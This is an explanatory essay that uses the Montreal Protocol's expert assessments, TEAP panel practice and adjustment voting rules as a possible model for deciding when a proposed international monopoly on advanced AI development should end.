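# Montreal Protocol adjustments as a model for certifying the end of an AI monopoly

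## The ozone treaty and the question of ending an AI monopoly

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Governments signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It supplements the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer and share research but set no limits on any chemical. The Protocol has 198 Parties (the states that have joined it and the European Union), including every member of the United Nations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The Secretariat is the UN office that services the Parties' meetings.

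The Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty. They commission an expert assessment, meet, and take a decision that binds all of them, including any that voted against it. Some researchers have proposed giving a single international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If governments created such a body, someone would eventually have to decide whether to end its exclusive right, and on what evidence. The Protocol's procedure might also work for that decision. No such body exists, so the comparison is between a treaty with almost four decades of practice and proposals that have not been tried.

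### Limits written to be revised

The 1987 text covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents, and three halons, common in fire-fighting equipment. The treaty caps each Party's production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and gives more weight to chemicals that destroy more ozone. *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* (Sofaer and Negroponte, 1987) summarised the first schedule for the US government: a freeze on CFC consumption at 1986 levels, a cut of 20 per cent by 1994 and a cut of 50 per cent by 1999. For halons it required only a freeze, starting three years after the treaty took effect. Developing countries with low consumption (under 0.3 kilograms per person a year) received ten extra years to comply. These countries, called Article 5 Parties after the article that sets out their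 terms, later received financial help as well.

The evidence for limiting even these eight chemicals was thin at the time. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, described it to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models gave different and sometimes contradictory forecasts each time scientists refined them, and none predicted global depletion within the next twenty years at existing emission levels. Most scientists regarded the seasonal "hole" over Antarctica as an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. Several European governments, along with Japan and the Soviet Union, argued that substitutes for CFCs did not exist or cost too much.

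The negotiators settled on a moderate first step and fixed dates for reviewing it. From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the Parties must assess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, including reports from expert panels. Benedick calls the result "a dynamic process" rather than a one-time solution. Documents from 1987 support his account, although as a negotiator looking back on a success he may have been inclined to overstate his foresight. Two months after the signing, Sofaer and Negroponte told the President that the assessments could add chemicals to the list, remove them, or change the schedule and the targets. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, Talbot's legal comment on the first round of revisions, also traces the periodic assessments to the drafters' awareness of how uncertain the science was.

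The treaty allowed revision in either direction. Under the original wording, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces in *Article 2*, the 50 per cent cut would apply unless a large majority of the Parties voted against it after considering the assessments, which they never had reason to do. About two weeks after the signing, an Antarctic expedition reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss on record. In March 1988 an international scientific panel concluded that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the collapse over Antarctica. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither finding. The Parties went on to control nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals and, later, 18 greenhouse gases that had come into use as substitutes. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported that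 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

### Adjustments, amendments and decisions

The Parties have three ways of changing what the treaty requires, and the differences matter for any attempt to copy it.

An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already controls. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) provides this power and, unusually, makes adjustments binding on every Party without ratification. In 2007, for example, the Parties agreed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less damaging substitutes for CFCs. Developed countries were to cut production and consumption by 75 per cent by 2010 and 90 per cent by 2015, and to finish the phase-out in 2020. Article 5 Parties were to freeze theirs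 in 2013 and finish in 2030, with cuts of 10, 35 and 67.5 per cent in between. Both groups kept a small allowance for servicing existing equipment.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it "astonishing" that scholars have written so little about the adjustment mechanism, because it avoids both of the usual methods of making international environmental law: letting a commission set rules that states may opt out of, and making every change wait for ratification. DeSombre credits adjustments with many of the most dramatic changes in the treaty's schedules, including the change from a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1999 to a complete phase-out by 1996 for developed countries.

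Not every adjustment tightens the Protocol's controls. One that the Parties made in Quito in November 2018 permits some remaining uses of HCFCs: servicing old fire-protection equipment, solvents in rocket engine manufacturing, and medical sprays for burns. The United Nations issued the formal notice, *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), on 21 December 2018, and the change took effect six months later, on 21 June 2019.

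An amendment changes the treaty itself, most often by adding a chemical. The Parties adopt it together, but it binds only those that ratify it. The latest, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) after seven years of negotiation. HFCs warm the climate strongly but do not destroy ozone, and their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year as industry gave up CFCs and HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the tenth anniversary, reports 175 ratifications, which means that 23 Parties to the Protocol had still not accepted its limits on HFCs.

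American practice shows the legal difference between amendments and adjustments. The Parties adopted an amendment and a set of adjustments at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen. In *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Clinton (1993) asked for the Senate's consent to the amendment and enclosed the adjustments for its information.

The third instrument is the ordinary decision of a Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference at which they conduct the treaty's business. The Ozone Secretariat counts 22 decisions at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. In one of them, the Parties approved steam plasma arc, a method of destroying concentrated CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. The approval has a legal effect because the treaty defines production as the amount a Party makes minus, among other things, the amount it destroys with technologies that the Parties have approved.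 A Party that uses steam plasma arc can therefore subtract the quantity it destroys from its total. Decisions of this kind settle details that the treaty text leaves open. The Parties also use them to allow continued production for uses that they agree are essential.

### One facility for advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that states set up by treaty a single, highly secure facility, which would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Such a body is an exclusive consortium. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no settled definition; one common definition is an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Among the plans for international control of AI, MAGIC is the purest form of exclusivity and most sharply raises the question of how an AI monopoly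 would end.

A global moratorium would protect the monopoly. Member states would forbid any training run, the computation that produces an AI model, above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations for 2023. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Because a state could buy its own hardware, members would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that have not joined the treaty or are violating it. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would continue as before.

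Researchers at the facility would put safety before capability. They would start by trying to match the abilities of the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, with designs they could prove safe. They would expand slowly if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. All member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as medical advances.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Scientists found that CFCs were harming the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the world moved to HFCs, which they call safer. The parallel holds in that governments generally agreed to restrict a dangerous technology, but it is weaker in two respects. First, the Protocol gave nobody a monopoly on CFCs or their replacements. Second, HFCs were safer only for the ozone layer, so the Parties had to restrict them too, seven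 years before the paper appeared. The HFC case shows that a technology can pass the test experts were asked to apply and still be harmful in another important way.

The paper contains no procedure for ending the monopoly. Its only provision for revising the threshold would tighten it, with MAGIC lowering the amount of computing power that outsiders may use as better algorithms reduce the amount needed to train powerful models. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the scheme as groundwork for long-term regulation, which suggests that something else might follow, and they say that they leave aside the legal rules and the politics. But they name no body that could declare the work finished, and no test that it would apply.

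### What certification would have to settle

Certification is the formal finding that the conditions for ending the consortium's exclusive right are now met. Whoever makes this finding would have to answer at least two substantive questions, and a treaty would have to specify in advance whose answers count.

Opening frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, to developers outside the consortium would be safe only if they had a safe method, had reason to keep using it, and could not easily turn the consortium's discoveries to other ends. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safe designs to carry a "safety tax", because a developer who connects a system to the internet and gives it more computing power will have a more capable and more saleable product. Competition therefore favours the unsafe version. They also warn that techniques for making small models more capable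 could, once public, make the largest models far more powerful.

The other question is whether the monopoly has become the greater danger. Whoever controlled the facility would control the only advanced AI in the world. The security rules in the MAGIC proposal would make abuse hard to see, since staff would work in separate compartments under secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that centralisation might slow safety research down. The consortium's members might be losing control of it while outsiders were still unable to build frontier AI safely, and certification would then mean choosing between two risks.

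That makes it hard to say who should decide whether the monopoly ends. The consortium's scientists would know the most about the technology, but their institution would stand to lose its privilege. Member governments would benefit from the monopoly, while governments outside it would have an incentive to call it dangerous. Independent experts could estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority to weigh that against the danger of concentrated power.

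The Montreal Protocol suggests a two-key design for certifying the end of an AI monopoly, in which nothing changes without both an expert assessment and a political vote. Under Article 2(9), the Parties may adjust limits "based on the assessments" of the expert panels, by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote. The panels cannot change a limit on their own. They also have less control than the Parties, who must start from an assessment but are not subject to a veto by the panels. For AI, adjustment looks like a better model than amendment, which needs ratification state by state. If ending exclusivity required ratification, the consortium's monopoly would be over for some countries and still in force for their neighbours.

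It is uncertain whether the model fits. In *Montreal Protocol at 30*, Birmpili (2018), writing from within the Ozone Secretariat, left open whether the treaty's structure could work outside environmental policy. AI poses a more specific difficulty, because the negotiators of 1987 designed the adjustment procedure mainly to tighten limits, and certification would lift one. When the Parties to the Protocol fail to agree, the existing restrictions stay in place until they try again. Under the same rule, an AI monopoly would continue if the consortium's members failed to agree, however dangerous it had become. The Parties have also used adjustments to make small exceptions, as in 2018, but they would have to use the slower amendment procedure to take a chemical off the controlled list altogether.

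## Commissioning the expert assessment

An adjustment begins with the assessment that Article 6 of the Protocol requires at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, the Parties must convene panels of qualified experts and decide who sits on them and what they study. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions to the Parties through the Ozone Secretariat.

The Parties have kept the same three panels since 1990, although the wording suggests new panels for each round. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports on whether industry can replace controlled chemicals, and at what cost. Each panel writes a full report every four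 years. The next three are due at the end of 2026, and the Parties will consider them in 2027.

Between full reports, the Parties ask the panels narrower questions. One concerns HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories release when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The emissions governments report do not match the amounts scientists infer from air measurements. According to the Ozone Secretariat, in November 2026, after an update from TEAP and the science panel, the Parties asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their own measurement-based estimates.

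### Whether the experts can block an adjustment

Article 2(9) bases adjustments on the assessments "made pursuant to Article 6". Under Article 6, the Parties make these assessments themselves, after the panels report to them. The legal basis for an adjustment is therefore the Parties' own judgement, not the panels' reports, although people who work on the treaty call those reports assessment reports.

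No clause requires the panels to recommend an adjustment, or even to find it feasible. The Parties could end a use of a chemical even if TEAP reported that it had no replacement there, or leave the limit alone even if TEAP reported that replacements were cheap and plentiful.

A panel could obstruct an adjustment only by failing to report. An opponent might then argue that the Parties had made no assessment on which to base the adjustment. That argument looks weak, because Article 6 requires only that the assessment be based on "available" information, and TEAP publishes annual progress reports between its four-yearly reports.

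Governments have more power to stop a question from reaching the experts. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that the Parties ask TEAP and the science panel to assess nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), an independent record of the talks, describes the reaction. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several others, objected that countries already had enough to do and that much of the gas comes from farming, on which many developing economies depend. Russia denied any link between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone. The European Union, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Africa were open to future discussion. Lesotho withdrew the proposal, saying that African countries needed to consult each other further, and the Parties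 closed the item for the time being.

Limiting nitrous oxide would take an amendment. For chemicals already on the controlled list, Article 6 makes this kind of delay harder because it requires an assessment every four years, whether or not any government asks for one. The panels have also had a standing request since 1992 to alert the Parties to significant developments. A treaty creating an AI monopoly would need a similar fixed date for review, or governments that benefited from the monopoly could stop the experts from considering whether to end it.

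### Who sits on TEAP

In 1989 the Parties set up four panels for the first round of assessments, and the following year they merged the technology and economics panels to form TEAP. TEAP now has 19 members and, together with its five technical options committees, draws on more than 150 volunteer experts. The committees cover refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps; foams; fire suppression; medical uses and chemicals; and methyl bromide, a pesticide. They do most of the technical work, and their co-chairs sit on the panel.

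The Parties adopted the current terms of reference in 2012, in decision XXIV/8. These provide for a panel of about 18 to 22 people: two or three co-chairs, the co-chairs of the committees, and two to four senior experts with skills that the others lack. The panel has since exceeded that number of senior experts. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), a briefing for that year's Meeting of the Parties, lists six whose terms were to end in 2026 alone.

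Only governments can nominate members of TEAP. The Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years and may reappoint them without limit, and many of the Protocol's experts have served for well over a decade. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its ordinary members in consultation with TEAP, without a vote of the Parties, and governments can put names forward at any time. TEAP publishes a table of the expertise it lacks, and since 2019 the Parties have urged governments to consult the table and TEAP's co-chairs before nominating anyone.

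About half of the members should come from Article 5 Parties. Six of the nine panel members whose terms were to end in 2026 came from such Parties (Brazil, China, Colombia, Costa Rica, India and Lebanon). The terms of reference set no quota for people from industry, but they call for a balance of expertise in the different alternatives to controlled chemicals, which in practice brings in people who work for the companies that make or use them.

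Once appointed, members serve as individuals, whoever nominated them. They may not represent governments, companies or campaign groups, or take instructions from them. A government that dislikes an expert's work can still decline to nominate that person again, and nearly half of the panel's seats came up for renewal in 2026, so governments had a real opportunity to do this. But each government controls only its own nominations, and the committees produce their reports by consensus, which makes it hard for one member to change a finding on a government's behalf.

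The conflict-of-interest rules rely mainly on disclosure. Every year members declare their jobs, consultancies, shareholdings, any patents or similar rights in the technologies under study, and who pays for their travel to meetings. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The member may then have to withdraw from all or part of the work. A job in the chemical or refrigeration industry does not by itself exclude anyone.

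### From a question to a report

TEAP's largest task of 2026 shows the working method from start to finish. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs Article 5 Parties incur in complying with the limits, and the Parties refill it every three years. At their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, the Parties asked TEAP to estimate how much the fund would need for 2027 to 2029.

TEAP answers such requests through a temporary task force. This one included committee co-chairs, senior experts from the panel, and independent consultants from Uganda and Grenada (TEAP, 2026). TEAP has had difficulty finding the right people every three years, so it is considering a permanent task force for the fund. A task force keeps its drafts confidential, works by consensus, and must record minority views. Observers may not attend its meetings, but outsiders can submit information.

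The task force published its report in May 2026, with an estimate of $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. For the low figure, it assumed, among other things, that the fund would pay for HCFC conversions in factories at historical cost levels and that money for HFC projects would build up gradually. For the high figure, it used the fund's cost guidelines for the HCFC conversions and assumed that the fund would pay for HFC projects earlier.

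In July the experts defended their work before the Open-ended Working Group, the yearly preparatory meeting open to all Parties. Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 Article 5 Parties still outside the Kigali Amendment would join it, and TEAP conceded that this was optimistic. The United States asked why the task force had measured reductions from each country's official baseline rather than its current consumption. TEAP replied that the Parties' instructions required it. Donor governments called the figures too high, while many Article 5 Parties wanted the estimate to cover more kinds of expense, such as digital monitoring tools.

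Negotiators then spent most of the week writing instructions for a revised report. They asked the task force to use cost data from the previous six years and to test other assumptions about HFC baselines, timetables and energy efficiency. They dropped a request for a study of monitoring technology after several delegations and the Secretariat objected that it was too broad for the overstretched experts. The supplementary report estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the November meeting in Kigali. Each end of the range was about 4 per cent lower than in the first report.

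The Parties settled on $695 million, little more than half of the revised low estimate, and $335 million of it was carried over from earlier years. The unspent money partly supports the donors' complaint about overestimates, though it could also mean that projects were running late. This was a funding decision rather than an adjustment, and donors have a direct reason to pay less, but it still shows how far the Parties may depart from figures that TEAP produced to inform their decision.

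The Parties followed the experts more closely on a narrower question, whether to approve steam plasma arc as a destruction method. Canada submitted data on the method, the Medical and Chemicals committee evaluated the data, and TEAP recommended approval. Canada then drafted a decision for the Parties, who approved the method in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) lists the method as "not determined" for halons and methyl bromide in its table of what the approval would cover. The approval therefore covered only the groups of chemicals for which the experts had recommended it.

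### Technical advice without policy advice

The recommendation on steam plasma arc is consistent with TEAP's mandate. Under its terms of reference, the panel presents technical and economic information relevant to policy, but it does not recommend policy, such as how quickly the world should stop making a gas, or judge how well a country's regulations work. It may make technical recommendations when the Parties specifically ask for them. Whether a machine destroys 99.99 per cent of a gas is a technical question, and the Parties have had a standing request for such evaluations since 1992.

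The refrigeration committee's work shows why the distinction is useful. Its members told delegates in July 2026 that no refrigerant is best in every respect. Carbon dioxide performs well in large systems at a reasonable cost. Propane performs very well in small ones, but safety standards limit how much of it a machine may contain. Other choices involve trade-offs between climate impact, energy use, price and the availability of trained technicians. A country with little money and few technicians might reasonably choose differently from a rich one. The committee can describe what each choice involves, but it has no technical basis for deciding how much safety or money a country should give up for a smaller effect on the climate, and it makes no recommendation on that point.

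Leaving such choices to governments also has a practical advantage, because the same experts must advise opposing countries year after year. A panel that told the Parties which phase-out date to adopt would be taking sides before negotiations began, and governments on the losing side would have a reason to nominate different people. TEAP instead gives a range of options and their costs, so opposing delegations can use the same report.

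TEAP still influences decisions by choosing which scenarios to calculate, because delegations find it harder to defend a course of action that no scenario covers. This is why governments spent so much of July arguing over the assumptions in the funding report. The American delegation complained that the task force was costing "maximalist" scenarios, while Article 5 Parties objected to what it had left out.

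### Engineers with an interest in the answer

TEAP relies on people from industry because much of what the Parties need to know is not in the scientific literature. One example is halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. The fire suppression committee expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years, yet aircraft now in production will depend on the gas for at least 50 years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the July 2026 meeting, a committee co-chair told delegates that the only serious alternative was a blend of carbon dioxide and a chemical called 2-BTP. Aircraft companies would not pay to develop it fully while they feared that new regulations might ban it. TEAP needs people with contacts in aviation to find out whether manufacturers will build the blend into their aircraft, which a chemist could not learn by testing whether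 it puts out fires.

The same example shows the weakness of relying on industry's account, since companies that would have to pay for a change have a reason to describe it as difficult. The European Union disputed the committee's assessment, pointing out that it had already approved the blend and had banned new halon systems in aircraft cargo compartments from the end of 2024. It also expected its coming chemical rules to exempt critical uses with no substitute. These measures would leave more halon for older aircraft and so make supplies last longer. TEAP agreed to re-examine its scenarios.

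PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals, many of which persist in the environment for a very long time, posed a harder test of TEAP's neutrality. Broad definitions of PFAS include many refrigerants and halon substitutes. In its July presentation, TEAP criticised the popular label "forever chemicals" as misleading, warned that broad rules could take useful substances off the market, and called for regulators to align their approaches across jurisdictions. When the European Union, which is preparing PFAS restrictions, asked about this, TEAP co-chair Ashley Woodcock answered that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral and that it had no wish to interfere in any government's regulation.

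Part of TEAP's presentation was clearly within its mandate. If a pending law discourages companies from developing a halon substitute, the Parties need to know. The call for regulators to align their approaches is harder to describe as neutral, and it suited the makers of fluorinated chemicals, who would benefit from narrower rules. This does not prove that industry members were behind it. The methyl bromide committee, for instance, told the same meeting that quarantine treatments with methyl bromide continue unabated despite effective and safer alternatives, a position that users of the pesticide would not welcome.

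The cost of taking part may favour industry more reliably than any attempt to influence a report. The Secretariat pays travel costs for experts from Article 5 Parties, but only occasionally finds funds for those from developed countries, who otherwise depend on their governments or employers. TEAP's members told delegates that government support was hard to obtain. A large company can afford to send an engineer to meetings for years, while a retired academic or a small environmental group often cannot. Disclosing who paid for the experts who attend does not help those who cannot afford to come.

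On balance, the case for including industry engineers is stronger if companies with different interests take part. Firms that sell a replacement gain when the Parties phase out the old chemical, so their engineers have a reason to challenge claims that nothing else will work. Governments can then question the assessment in public, as the European Union did over halons. Both checks would be weaker for an AI monopoly, because nobody outside the consortium could lawfully have built the systems in question.

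### Reorganising the panel in 2025 and 2026

TEAP's workload has grown as the Protocol has expanded from ozone into climate. Discussion of its structure goes back to 2010, and in 2023 the Parties asked it to suggest new ways to organise itself and its committees. TEAP presented options in 2025, and its co-chairs met interested governments that July. At the Nairobi meeting in November, those governments concluded that it was not the right time to restructure and postponed the subject until the following year.

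In 2026 TEAP went further and told the Parties which options it preferred. It wanted to keep the refrigeration committee whole, with two subcommittees of about 20 people each, and most governments that spoke seemed content with that. There was more disagreement over the Medical and Chemicals committee. Its 40 or so members already worked in two groups, one on inhalers and other medical products and the other on industrial chemicals. TEAP proposed making these formal subcommittees. The United Kingdom and the European Union favoured two separate committees, because the subjects had diverged and each needed full attention. Helen Tope, one of the committee's co-chairs, replied that the groups regularly worked together on shared questions and that separating them would not help. She asked for a fourth co-chair instead.

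Experts who advise on their own organisation have an interest in the result, whether or not they work for a company. When the United States raised this, TEAP admitted it might have introduced bias by asking the committees whether they should be restructured. Other governments were more concerned about who would serve. Senegal wanted more experts from Africa and other developing regions, with mentoring for new ones. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep seats for countries with very hot climates, where some cooling equipment performs differently. Australia argued that senior experts should not sit on both the panel and a committee at the same time.

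The July talks ran out of time, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin called a decision in November unlikely because the fund and the four-yearly reports would take up attention. The Parties nevertheless decided in Kigali to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee. The methyl bromide and foams committees will report every two years unless the Parties need something sooner, and some in-person technical meetings will be held less often.

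These changes should ease the load on volunteers and save money, which is also short. The Secretariat has warned that, on current trends, the trust fund that pays for the Protocol's operations could fall below its required reserve by 2031. The Parties also moved TEAP's presentation of its progress report online and, as a trial, cut the 2027 meeting of the Open-ended Working Group from five days to four. Governments are due to question the panels about their new four-yearly reports that year.

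## Proposing an adjustment and voting on it

Once the Parties have an assessment, a government that wants to change a limit has to make a specific proposal. Under Article 2(9)(b), the Secretariat must send the proposal to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. For a Meeting of the Parties in early November, the deadline falls in early May. If the Open-ended Working Group meets in July, as it did in 2026, governments can question the proposal and suggest changes well before the Parties decide.

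The notice period gives ministries time to consult the companies that make or use a chemical, and it prevents a majority from surprising delegations that have no instructions. The article does not specify how far the Parties may alter a proposal after the Secretariat has circulated it. They need some freedom to alter it in order to compromise. But if they changed it drastically, a government that lost the vote could argue that it had not received six months' notice of the text that was adopted.

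At the meeting, the Parties must "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". Consensus requires only that no Party present formally objects, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent or asking for its reservations to be recorded. If the Parties have exhausted all efforts at consensus, they may vote, and adoption then takes two-thirds of the Parties present and voting. In normal treaty usage, "present and voting" covers only Parties that vote yes or no, so abstentions and absences reduce the number of yes votes needed. The article does not specify who decides that the efforts have failed, or how long the Parties must keep trying.

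Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* describes a last-resort vote as ordinary UN practice, but the ozone treaty is unusual in making the result binding.

### From consumption shares to group majorities

The two-thirds rule has always come with an extra condition. In the 1987 text, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, the Parties voting yes also had to represent at least half of all Parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The negotiators made it harder to cancel the original schedule's last step, a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, than to go beyond the schedule. Cancelling that cut required two-thirds of the Parties voting and two-thirds of CFC consumption.

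The consumption test protected the countries that would have to make the largest cuts. A few industrial countries that together used more than half of the chemicals could defeat a proposal that every other Party supported. Most developing countries had very little weight under this test because they consumed little, which was also what qualified them for the extra ten years.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the Parties agreed to replace the test. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the UN Environment Programme's text of the London Amendment, deletes the words about consumption and requires a majority of the Article 5 Parties present and voting and a majority of the other Parties present and voting, a rule called a concurrent majority. The two-thirds requirement for the Parties as a whole stayed in place. Because the new rule came in an amendment, it needed ratification and could not govern the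 adjustments the Parties made at the same meeting.

In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, Gallagher (1992) explains the change as a sign of the Parties' new concern for developing countries with low consumption. Gallagher attended the London meeting as legal adviser to Australia's youth delegation. At that meeting, the Parties also set up the Multilateral Fund and gave it the same voting rule, so neither donors nor recipients could control it alone.

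The developed countries also had a practical reason to share control of the limits. They wanted China and India to join the treaty, and planned to raise the fund from $160 million to as much as $240 million if such countries did. Both had large populations and growing economies, and their future use of CFCs could have cancelled out cuts elsewhere. Joining would have been a considerable risk for them if the rich countries could tighten the limits without them. This connection between the voting rule and the effort to recruit new members is a plausible inference from the timing.

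The change also fits a longer dispute about voting in international organisations. Developing countries began to oppose weighted voting and press for voting by blocs in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models. The consumption test was a form of weighted voting, and in London the Parties replaced it with voting by blocs.

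Individual heavy consumers lost the most voting power. The United States now had the same voting power as any other developed country, although developed countries kept a veto as a group. Article 5 Parties gained their own veto, regardless of how much they consumed.

The old test might eventually have worked against the developed countries it first favored. They had to give up CFCs first, and as their consumption fell, a few large developing countries would have accounted for a growing share of what remained. Because the test gave more power to countries that consumed more, these few could then have blocked further cuts.

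### Counting the votes of 150 Parties

If 150 Parties vote on an adjustment, 110 of them Article 5 Parties, it needs at least 100 yes votes to be adopted. These must include at least 56 from the Article 5 Parties and at least 21 from the other 40.

| Yes votes from the 110 Article 5 Parties | Yes votes from the 40 other Parties | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 130 | Fails, because 20 of 40 is not a majority |
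| 75 | 25 | 100 | Passes, despite 50 votes against |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | Passes, despite 50 votes against |
| 59 | 40 | 99 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

Whether opponents can block a proposal therefore depends on how they are split between developed and developing countries, as well as on how many there are. Twenty developed countries can stop a proposal that 130 Parties support, while 50 opponents spread across both groups cannot stop one that the other 100 support.

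The requirement for 56 Article 5 votes makes no difference in this example, because at most 40 of the 100 yes votes can come from the other group, so at least 60 must come from Article 5 Parties. The same is true whenever Article 5 Parties outnumber the rest by more than two to one, and in the actual Protocol the ratio is about three to one. If everyone votes, the group rule now protects only the developed countries. Without it, the 110 Article 5 Parties in the example could adopt an adjustment even if all 40 developed countries opposed it.

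The group rule protected developing countries when few of them had joined. If 60 Parties had voted, only 20 of them under Article 5, the 40 developed countries could have reached two-thirds by themselves. Under the group rule, they would also have needed the votes of at least 11 of the 20. The wording of the rule stayed the same, but it came to protect rich countries as more developing countries joined.

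Abstentions lower the number of votes a proposal needs. If 30 of the 110 Article 5 Parties abstain, 120 votes remain and the threshold falls to 80. The proposal also needs 41 of the 80 remaining Article 5 votes, and this group requirement can again change the result, but only by one vote: if 40 developed countries and 40 Article 5 Parties vote yes, the proposal has two-thirds of the total but only half of the Article 5 votes, so it fails. Because abstaining makes adoption easier, a government that wants to stop an adjustment should vote no.

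Legal scholars Posner and Sykes argue, in Forethought's summary, that a higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted. Requiring a majority in each group has a similar effect. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, combines a two-thirds rule with safeguards for four groups of states. Adding groups protects more interests but also gives small numbers of governments more ways to block a decision.

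### Whether the Parties have ever voted on an adjustment

The parties to the Montreal Protocol appear never to have adopted an adjustment by majority vote. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, a study of whether the UN climate talks should adopt majority voting, says that the parties had made all their decisions by consensus. Those decisions include the adjustments up to 2007, among them the large cuts of the 1990s.

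The news site Grist reported in November 2025 that the Protocol's Parties "didn't vote on anything until 2016", but did not say what they voted on that year. The vote probably did not adopt an adjustment, because the Parties made none in 2016. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and others followed in 1999, 2007 and 2018. The vote could have been on a proposal that failed, a procedural question or an election.

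The Parties have probably made every adjustment by consensus. The evidence for this is good up to 2007 but somewhat weaker for 2018, because neither source establishes how the Parties adopted that year's adjustment. The 2018 adjustment allowed a few narrow uses of HCFCs, so it is unlikely to have prompted the first contested vote on the treaty's limits.

### What an unused vote can do

A voting rule may influence negotiations even if nobody invokes it. When a decision requires consensus, a government that objects can hold out until the others meet its demands. If the others can outvote it, it has to consider what it will get if it loses, and it may do better to accept an exemption or a later deadline while the majority still wants its agreement.

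Kemp compares the vote to a nuclear threat and argues that it encourages compromise by making obstruction less rewarding. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote. This overstates the effect, since governments sometimes agree without that threat, and it has little force against a group large enough to defeat the proposal. In the 150-Party example, a lone objector has good reason to settle, but 20 developed countries acting together can still block the adjustment. Governments that benefited from an AI monopoly could likewise defeat a vote to end it if they controlled one of the voting groups.

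Kemp also admits that it is hard to show that voting changes what governments decide, rather than how quickly they decide it. One survey he cites found that 79 per cent of a large sample of international institutions practised consensus, while only 47 per cent had it in their rules. Many organisations evidently avoid votes that their rules allow. Their members may be responding to the threat of a vote, or they may prefer to agree, and it is impossible to tell which from a tally of decisions.

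The most direct evidence would be a negotiating record showing that an objector gave way without a new concession after others proposed a vote. If the objector received money or an exemption at the same time, that might be why it gave way. Private notes and interviews would probably be more useful than official reports, because delegates have little reason to threaten a vote in public.

The 1990 change in the voting formula offers another test. If the prospect of a vote influenced bargaining, large consumers should have had to concede more after they lost their special weight, and governments in the middle of each group should have become more important. But the Parties created the fund at the same time and large developing countries began to join, so the effect of the voting rule would be hard to isolate.

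One could also compare adjustments with amendments, which a government can avoid by not ratifying them. If fear of losing a vote makes governments compromise, they should settle adjustments sooner than amendments. The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate, but that may be because adding a whole family of chemicals is a much larger step than moving one deadline.

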